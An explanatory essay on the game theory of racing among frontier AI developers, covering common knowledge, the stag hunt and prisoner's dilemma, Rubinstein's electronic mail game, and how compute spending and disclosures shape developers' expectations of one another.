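# Common knowledge and race dynamics among frontier AI developers

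## What is common knowledge, and why does it matter in a race?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies fit that description in late 2026. Five of them (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with the chip company Nvidia. All six are American, and their Chinese competitors are not parties to the accord. The signatories committed to safety controls and audits, but the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

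Their competition is a race in the sense that coming first brings a reward and going faster raises the risk of disaster. In Gan's model, the developers compete for a commercial prize, and a developer that reaches a given level of capability before the others has a better chance of winning it. But a catastrophe that starts with any one developer's models destroys what all of them have at stake, so a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan measures this danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe strikes given that it has not struck yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent over a year.

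A developer that slows down alone may lose its commercial position to a rival, whose models remain as dangerous as before. The choice between racing (developing at full speed) and pausing (halting capability development for a time) therefore depends largely on what each developer expects the others to do. Several chief executives said in 2026 that they would go slower if their rivals did. How much this willingness can achieve depends on who knows about it and who knows that the others know.

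### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge. Frontier developers could be in the same position as the students before anyone speaks. Each might privately judge the next generation of models too dangerous to build quickly, while believing that its rivals are not worried.

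The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about shared practices such as the meanings of words. He argued that nobody has to think through the endless chain of knowledge, because a few conditions generate it. Anyone who has reason to believe that a public event happened must also have reason to believe that everyone else has such reason, and the event must give each person reason to believe the fact in question. If people also know that they share the same background information and standards of reasoning, the rest of the chain follows. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", since these conditions don't guarantee that the fact is true. A group of companies could hold in common a mistaken belief about how close one of them is to a breakthrough.

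*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) put the definition into mathematical form. Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into groups of states that the person cannot tell apart. For two people, we can build a list that begins with every state person 1 cannot rule out, given the true state. We then add every state that person 2 could not rule out if any state on the list were true, do the same for person 1, and keep alternating until no new states appear. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state on the list. The list can grow long when people see different things, which helps explain why private reports are a poor way of creating common knowledge. In Aumann's example, an event becomes common knowledge because both people are present and see each other there.

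Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, however different their evidence. Knowing each other's figures is not enough. In Aumann's counterexample, which has four equally likely states, person 1 puts the probability of an event at 1/2 and person 2 puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, yet they still disagree, because person 2 thinks person 1 may not know person 2's figure. The theorem implies that if two developers had the same priors and their estimates of the danger were common knowledge, those estimates would be equal. Aumann was cautious about applying the theorem in practice, since people who respect one another's opinions often disagree heartily about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors.

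### What a public announcement adds

A public statement can change behaviour even when it gives nobody a new fact about the world. The standard illustration is a picnic at which two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy. Neither moves at the first ring, but both wipe their faces at the second. Each has reasoned that if their own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Without the announcement this inference fails, because a diner who saw only clean faces would have no reason to think their own was messy, so sitting still would not be evidence of what they saw. The same reasoning works with more messy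 diners, but it takes as many rings as there are messy diners.

Who talks privately with whom also matters. Michael Chwe modelled people who will join a revolt only if enough others join, and who know the intentions only of those they talk to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with four people, which carries over easily to four developers that will each pause only if at least three of the four do. If the developers are linked in a square, so that each talks with two neighbours, each knows that three developers, itself included, are willing. Nobody pauses, because no developer can tell whether its neighbours also know of enough willing partners. With the same number of conversations, three developers could instead all talk with one another while the fourth talks with only one of them. The willingness of the three is then common knowledge among them, and they can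 pause together while the fourth stays out.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Two games between developers A and B show how far each side's expectations can affect the outcome. The table gives A's payoffs in arbitrary units, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| A's choice | B pauses | B races |
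|---|---|---|
| A pauses (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| A races, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| A races, stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B pauses (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0), which makes racing a dominant strategy. The only equilibrium is for both to race and receive 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get by pausing together. Better information about the rival does not help, because a developer that was certain its rival would pause would still race.

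The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A lone racer now gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the danger it creates for itself cancels out the rest of the prize. Pausing is now the better choice if the rival pauses, but racing is still better if the rival races. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race.

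Whether A should pause or race depends on the probability p that A assigns to B's pausing. A's expected payoff is 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so pausing is at least as good when p is at least 2/3. At even odds, A would expect 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race. Compared with racing, pausing gains A 1 if B also pauses (4 minus 3) and loses A 2 if B races (2 minus 0). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/3. Anything that reduces the loss from pausing alone lowers the threshold. If the lone pauser received 1 instead of 0, for example, it would fall to 1/2.

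B faces the same calculation about A, so A's confidence that B will pause depends on how confident A thinks B is in A, which depends on what A thinks B thinks about A's confidence in B, and so on. Common knowledge that both will pause would give each a sufficient reason to pause in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still do better by racing. This is why researchers argue over which of the two games the AI race resembles.

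### The electronic mail game

Two developers who come close to common knowledge may still act quite differently than they would if they had it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example, based on a computer science problem in which two generals can win only by attacking together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

Suppose the danger from the next generation of models is equally likely to be high or low. A and B have the stag hunt payoffs if it is high and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which make racing dominant, if it is low. Only A observes the danger directly. If it is high, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically sends a confirmation, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. A and B can each see how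 many messages their own computer has sent.

If B has received no message, either danger is low (prior probability 0.5) or danger is high and A's message was lost (prior probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). B therefore puts the chance of low danger at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, and A races when danger is low. Even if A would pause under high danger, B's expected payoff is only about 0.36 from pausing, compared with about 2.09 from racing, so B races.

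Now suppose that A knows danger is high, has sent its message and has heard nothing back. Either the message was lost (probability 0.1), or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). A therefore assigns a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, to its own message having been lost, in which case B has received nothing and races. The chance that B pauses is at most 0.47, well below the two-thirds that A needs to pause. So A races, even though it knows that danger is high.

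B faces the same problem if it has received A's message, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more. It thinks there is a probability of about 0.53 that its confirmation was lost, in which case A has heard nothing back and races. So B races too. The same argument applies to A after the next confirmation, to B after the one following, and so on indefinitely. After seventeen deliveries, both developers know that danger is high, and each knows that the other knows it, through many levels of such knowledge. They still race and get 2 each. If high danger had been common knowledge, they could have paused and got 4 each.

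A more reliable network does not help them. If each message fails with probability ε, a sender who hears nothing back assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to its own message having been lost, according to Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. That probability stays above one half however small ε becomes, because a reply can be lost only if the original message arrived. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result extends beyond the unusual set-up of two players with automatic replies. It also holds with more realistic message timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

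Many readers have found the conclusion hard to believe, and Rubinstein acknowledged that most people would expect the players to cooperate after a handful of confirmations. The philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes this result to the assumption that the players are perfectly rational and commonly know it. He shows that the two can coordinate after a finite number of messages if one player thinks it likely enough that the other will take the risk of cooperating regardless of expected payoffs. On this view, a reputation for being somewhat stubborn about safety could help a developer more than another round of confirmations.

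### Common p-belief

Perfect common knowledge may be impossible even for people standing side by side. Lederman imagines two people looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. Each thinks the mast may look a centimetre shorter to the other, who may in turn think it looks a centimetre shorter still to the first. By repeating this step, one can argue that they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres. Other philosophers dispute the argument. In practice, it matters more whether something weaker than common knowledge is enough.

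Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker condition that has become the standard reply to the electronic mail game. It requires a high probability at every level, whereas Rubinstein's players have certainty only up to some level. As Kajii and Morris (1997) restate the definition in *Common p-Belief*, an event is common p-belief when every player gives it a probability of at least p, every player gives a probability of at least p to the claim that all of them do, and so on without end. This is essentially common knowledge when p is 1, and if p is close enough to 1, players can behave much as they would under common knowledge.

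In the stag hunt between A and B, common 2/3-belief is close enough to common knowledge for both developers to pause. Suppose high danger is common 2/3-belief and each developer plans to pause exactly when that is the case. Each then believes the other is at least two-thirds likely to pause, which makes pausing worthwhile.

The developers can easily reach that condition if they do without confirmations. Suppose, following an example of Morris and Shin, that A sends a single message when danger is high and B sends no reply. A believes with probability 0.9 that the message arrived. If B pauses on receiving it, A can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from pausing and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 from racing, so A pauses. If B receives the message, it knows that A is pausing, so it pauses too. High danger is then common 0.9-belief, and the two pause together in nine out of ten cases of high danger. In the tenth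 case, A pauses alone and gets nothing. With automatic confirmations, high danger never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive. This is because a missing reply gives A a reason for doubt that it would not have had if it had expected no reply.

Binding commitments offer another way out. Suppose that, before any message is sent, A can commit to pausing whenever danger is high, and B can commit to pausing whenever it has received at least one message. When danger is high, A would then get 3.6 on average and B 3.9, even with the confirmations running, compared with the 2 that each gets from racing. If they can't bind themselves, they can't carry out this plan, because A will want to race as soon as it fails to hear back.

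A smaller penalty for pausing alone can have much the same effect. If a lone pauser got 1.5, a developer would need only a one-third chance that its rival was pausing. If A heard nothing back, it would still put the probability that B had received the message at 0.47, which is enough for A to pause. Morris and Shin prove more generally that when the threshold is below one half and the dangerous state is likely enough beforehand, coordination is possible under any system of messages.

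Coordination also depends on who delivers the news. In Rubinstein's email game, one player informs the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can then choose the riskier and more rewarding action without anything close to common knowledge.

All these results concern a choice between two actions. A developer can also choose any pace between full speed and a halt, and coordinating on a sliding scale is harder. Morris and Shin imagine two friends who want to meet at the same spot on a long street, preferably at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet. One friend sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Each moves a little towards where the other would stand if the forecast were wrong, the other adjusts in turn, and the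 two meeting spots converge. However small the chance of error, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot in all weather. Developers' interests differ from the friends', since each developer would rather be slightly ahead than level, so the example only tentatively suggests that a fixed common pace, or a pause, may be easier to sustain than a pace that varies with an estimate of danger that the developers only almost share.

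## What do developers know about one another, and how does it drive spending on compute?

A developer has to judge from scattered evidence how likely its rivals are to pause. Most of that evidence is about what they have already built or bought rather than what they plan to do next.

Much of what developers can see of one another is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run AI models. Compute buyers are companies that order or rent compute on a large scale, whether or not they train their own models. The table lists the main ways developers and compute buyers observe one another.

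| Channel | What rivals can learn | When they learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases and benchmark scores | What a finished model can do, and at what price | Often months after the developer began using it internally |
| Papers | Methods, if the developer chooses to publish them | Months later, or never |
| Staff moves | Methods, plans and failed experiments | At once, but the knowledge ages quickly |
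| Leaks | Almost anything, often without context | Unpredictably |
| Company filings | Spending, contracts and future commitments | About a month after each quarter, for listed companies |
| Chip orders and sales | How much computing power is on its way | Sometimes before delivery, sometimes months after |
| Satellite images and permits | The size of a site and its likely opening date | Up to about two years before the site is complete |

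### How developers watch one another

Rivals can test a new model on the day of its release, but they learn little from this about how it works. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the model's size, training method and training compute, citing competition and safety. Knowing that something is possible can still help rivals work out how to do it. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing its recipe. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper on its method. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

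Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. In 2025 Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new Superintelligence Labs. Trade-secret law forbids recruits from handing over confidential methods, but they still remember which approaches failed.

A company's filing can reveal information about another company. On May 20, 2026, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, filed a prospectus for its share offering. The prospectus showed that Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A revised version, which Robonomics' *SpaceX* quotes, gave the capacity as about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Rivals thus learned of a large addition to Anthropic's compute within weeks of the deal. Anthropic submitted its own draft prospectus confidentially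 on June 1, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, so competitors could not read it.

Draft filings sometimes leak. PitchBook, a financial data company, saw an early version of the SpaceX prospectus. The draft listed the construction cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX cut this figure from the final text, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

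Chip sales are harder to trace to a particular developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* pieces them together from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Working out who uses the chips takes more guesswork, because OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total compute over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million. The 90 percent range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. These estimates came out in September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe, and readers still could not tell which of the two developers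 had more compute.

Data centres are much easier to spot. Epoch AI (2026) predicted the capacity of unbuilt parts of Colossus 2 from building plans, counts of cooling units, a local utility's notice of power requests, statements by Elon Musk and the SpaceX filing. Such predictions can be far off. On December 2, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the projected compute of a Google site in Cedar Rapids from 670,000 to 2,484,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's database also covers only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Photographs of a data centre's roof cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

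The channels also differ in how close they come to creating common knowledge. A leak or a new recruit may inform one company without the others knowing. But executives announce spending plans on earnings calls that every competitor can hear, and every competitor knows the others are listening. So the developers come close to common knowledge of how much the listed companies among them are spending. They have no similar common knowledge of the state of a rival's research or its willingness to slow down.

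### Released and internal models

A developer's public models show only a lower bound on what it can do. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Until then, anyone judging Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also reports Anthropic's disclosure in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. A strong internal model may therefore help its developer build the next one faster, and competitors will see the speedup only later, if at all.

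Caution about releases makes this gap harder to judge. By August 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, and OpenAI had announced a pause in developing some of its models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) listed several explanations for the lull. The developers might have been frightened by what their models could do, trying to shut out competitors, curbing their spending before going public, or short of compute. These look much the same from outside, so rivals cannot easily tell whether a developer that releases nothing is responsibly withholding a dangerous model, has nothing ready, or is racing ahead in private.

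### How one order leads to another

Suppose buyer A announces a data centre twice the size of buyer B's largest. If more compute lets A train a better model, B may lose customers and researchers unless it catches up. If B waited to see the model, it would then need up to two years to build a comparable site, so it has to respond to the announcement. Since August 2024 the record for the largest AI data centre has passed between SpaceX, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which runs its site for Anthropic, and Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This looks like leapfrogging, although the same pattern could appear if several companies were growing quickly for their own reasons.

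A's order also uses up chips, memory and grid connections that B may want later. In February 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that suppliers' lead times were growing, The Decoder reported. S&P Global (2026) called power the main constraint on new capacity. A buyer that expects a shortage has reason to order early and to order more than it needs, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else. Some of the extra spending goes toward higher prices. Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion and attributed the increase to higher memory prices, according to UncoverAlpha's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta Q2 earnings* (2026).

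A small example shows how the fear of falling behind adds up. Let A build x units of capacity and B build y. Serving customers earns A 8x − x² after costs, so without a rival A would build 4 units and earn 16. Now suppose that each buyer also wants to be 2 units ahead of the other, and that any shortfall costs it the square of the shortfall. A's payoff becomes

8x − x² − (y + 2 − x)²

and A does best where 8 − 2x + 2(y + 2 − x) = 0, which gives x = 3 + y/2. If B builds 4, A builds 5. B sees this and builds 5.5, A goes to 5.75, and the two keep responding to each other until both reach 6. Neither is ahead, and each earns 8. Had both stayed at 4, neither would have been ahead either, and each would have earned 12. They cannot rest there without an agreement, because a buyer that moved alone from 4 to 5 would raise its payoff from 12 to 14.

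A visible order can also discourage a rival. The economist Avinash Dixit explained how in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). An established firm may threaten to flood the market if a newcomer enters, but nobody will believe the threat if carrying it out would lose the firm money. Once the firm has paid for a factory, it only has to cover running costs, so it will use the factory even when prices are low. The newcomer sees the factory, expects to face its output, and builds less or stays away. Building the factory is a commitment, a step that makes it costly or impossible to go back on a stated course.

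For example, suppose that A and B compete only for customers, and that each unit of capacity earns 12 − x − y after costs, where x and y are the units A and B build. If they choose at the same time, each builds 4 units and earns 16. If A visibly builds 6 first, B does best by building 3, and A earns 18 to B's 9. The danger is that both build 6, each expecting the other to back down, and the profit on every unit falls to zero.

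So an order tends to provoke a rival that wants the lead and to deter one that only wants customers, and a buyer that understands its rival can plan for this. In the contest for the lead, if A orders first, knowing that B will respond with y = 3 + x/2, A does best to build 5.2 units instead of 6, and B then builds 5.6. Both earn more than the 8 they each get when they escalate to 6 units.

AI capacity is a weaker commitment than Dixit's factory. Amazon, quoted by UncoverAlpha, said it starts paying for a data centre two years before servers go in but buys the servers only a few months ahead. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described chips as the largest part of the cost and said the company could slow those purchases if demand changed. Rented capacity can be an even weaker commitment. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their contract at 90 days' notice, although PitchBook (2026) estimated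 that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A developer that wanted to slow down could therefore cancel or postpone more than one would expect from the headline figures.

### What the largest buyers are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets between July and September 2026. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars, with Microsoft's spending for the quarter taken from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

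| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| All four | 210.2 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Not all of this pays for AI. For example, about $51 billion of Amazon's total went to its cloud division. But the plans grew during the year, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down significantly. Their longer-term obligations are even larger. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg tally for these four companies and Oracle that includes $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The companies count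 such obligations differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Sales of Google's own chips have recently grown faster. The computing power of shipments by Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

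In November 2026, the largest data centre by power was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

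Executives disagree about which mistake would be worse. Fortune (2026) reported that when an analyst asked Pichai in February what kept him up at night, he named compute capacity and the power, land and supplies it depends on. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and insisted that the company could fund its plans.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries more about buying too much compute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that at the end of 2025 he described a dilemma, because data centres take years to set up and nobody can predict revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. Two months later, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said the company would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year on the assumption that this growth would continue,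 and revenue then grew only fivefold or arrived a year late. Anthropic therefore buys less and accepts the risk of running short.

The four giants have more room for error, but less than before. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, partly because its search business had slowed.

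### Racing or serving customers?

Executives usually give a simpler reason for the spending: customers want more compute than the companies can supply. Hood said so again in October, and the sales figures support her. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's rose by 48 percent. Earlier in the year, Pichai told analysts that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if capacity had kept up with demand, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI*. Amazon reported in the summer that customers had already reserved most of its capacity for 2027. Siegler adds that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Since Amazon spends more than anyone, fear of losing the lead cannot fully explain the spending.

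But some of these customers are in the race. Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed to take several gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026, to about $50 billion. If OpenAI places an order because it fears Google, the order still appears in a cloud company's accounts as customer demand. Microsoft points out that nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue comes from customers other than frontier developers, but that figure covers every kind of cloud service, and developers may well account for a larger share of new AI capacity.

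Meta fits the racing explanation best. It has only begun to consider selling compute, and it uses much of its capacity to train its own models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the company needs control over those models. But he also says outsiders have offered Meta considerably more for its compute than it paid.

Quarterly spending totals cannot show whether developers are racing, because news of strong demand reaches all of them at about the same time and they would raise their spending together even if they ignored one another. A surprise compute order that carried no news about customers would be better evidence. Rivals whose own customer orders had not changed should raise their spending plans if they are racing, and keep or trim them if they are competing for customers. A slump in demand would provide another test, because a racing developer would keep adding research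 capacity through it. Figures on how each company divides new compute between training and serving customers would also help, but most companies do not disclose them.

For now, customer demand seems to explain most of the spending by Microsoft and Amazon, while fear of falling behind probably matters more at Meta and among the developers that rent their compute. If so, learning that a rival was willing to slow down might change how developers use chips more than how many the cloud companies buy.

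### Misjudging a rival

Buyers that respond to their rivals' plans can also respond to plans that do not exist. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb helped to launch the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one first. By 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this until November 1944, when they found convincing evidence in papers captured in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone. But correcting the mistake did little to stop the project, which by then had money, staff and other purposes. Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

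In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about his production lines, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence analysts with new satellite photographs estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers, fewer than the United States. Kennedy had already expanded the American programme. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, conceded in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. AI developers also have reason to boast, because they need to impress investors and recruits. Satellite photographs are more useful for counting data centres than for checking claims about what a model can do.

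The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly beliefs about a rival can shift. DeepSeek released the model on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors concluded that developers might need far fewer chips than they had thought. Many relied on DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices.

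DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December, a month before the crash. In January its app rose to the top of the American download charts, so every investor could now see that the others had noticed. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", treating it as a reason to race harder. Within three weeks of R1's release, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, which buy the chips, had all announced large increases in their spending for 2025. Capital spending by the largest buyers rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

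## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

If the AI race is a stag hunt, developers may need only assurance that their rivals will pause, because each would then have reason enough to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance is not enough, so developers need something that changes their payoffs, such as fines, legal liability or a binding contract.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

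Many people believe that stopping would be too risky for anyone in the AI race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superhuman AI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds it and keeps it under control, the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

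*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models this question formally. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The players are two countries, though the same structure could describe two developers. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI.

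The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B from using the technology later. At equal pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

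g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when g is greater than c. When c is greater than g, they are in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, for example, then g is 2. A shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 3 gives a stag hunt.

In this model, the damage c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a rival accelerates, a country can therefore win back g by accelerating too, without adding to the damage. This makes mutual acceleration an equilibrium however large c becomes. Holding back avoids c only if the rival also holds back, so a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least g/c. If g is 2, this threshold is two-thirds when c is 3 and one quarter when c is 8.

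Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries invest and earn income each round until AGI arrives. In one example, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and each country never changes its pace. With g at 2 and c at 3, mutual restraint would be stable if only AGI mattered, but it breaks down if accelerating alone brings in more than about 0.11 of extra income per round. This could matter a great deal for companies, which depend on income from the models they sell before AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation can restore cooperation if AGI is probably far off and joint restraint earns more per round than joint acceleration.

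The report concludes that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. It also calls for verification, because in every version of the game a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. The electronic mail game supports the conclusion about common knowledge better than RAND's model does. RAND's model assumes both countries already agree about the benefits and risks, so it cannot show what happens when they don't.

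Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, get a prisoner's dilemma from rivalry alone. They give each of two competing economies the utility function

U<sub>i</sub> = m<sub>i</sub> − ψm<sub>j</sub>, with ψ > 0

where m<sub>i</sub> is the economy's own AI capability, m<sub>j</sub> is its rival's, and ψ measures how much the rival's capability hurts. Safety work uses the same scarce expert time as capability work, so each economy cuts safety to the minimum.

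Suppose that ψ is 1.5, and that an economy reaches a capability of 1 if it rushes and 0.6 if it is careful. Each gets −0.3 if both are careful and −0.5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 0.1 and the careful one gets −0.9. Each economy therefore does better by 0.4 if it rushes, whatever the other does, although both would prefer both being careful to both rushing. But the function has no term for a disaster that hits both sides. If a rush by one or both sides lowered both payoffs by the same amount, and that amount was more than 0.4, the game would become a stag hunt, as in RAND's model.

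A company that pays nothing when its AI systems fail will spend as little as possible on checking them, so Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules and insurance to make failure more expensive. This should work better against careless releases than against catastrophes, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing towards superintelligence face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, because the race could bring war or loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing endangers even the winner.

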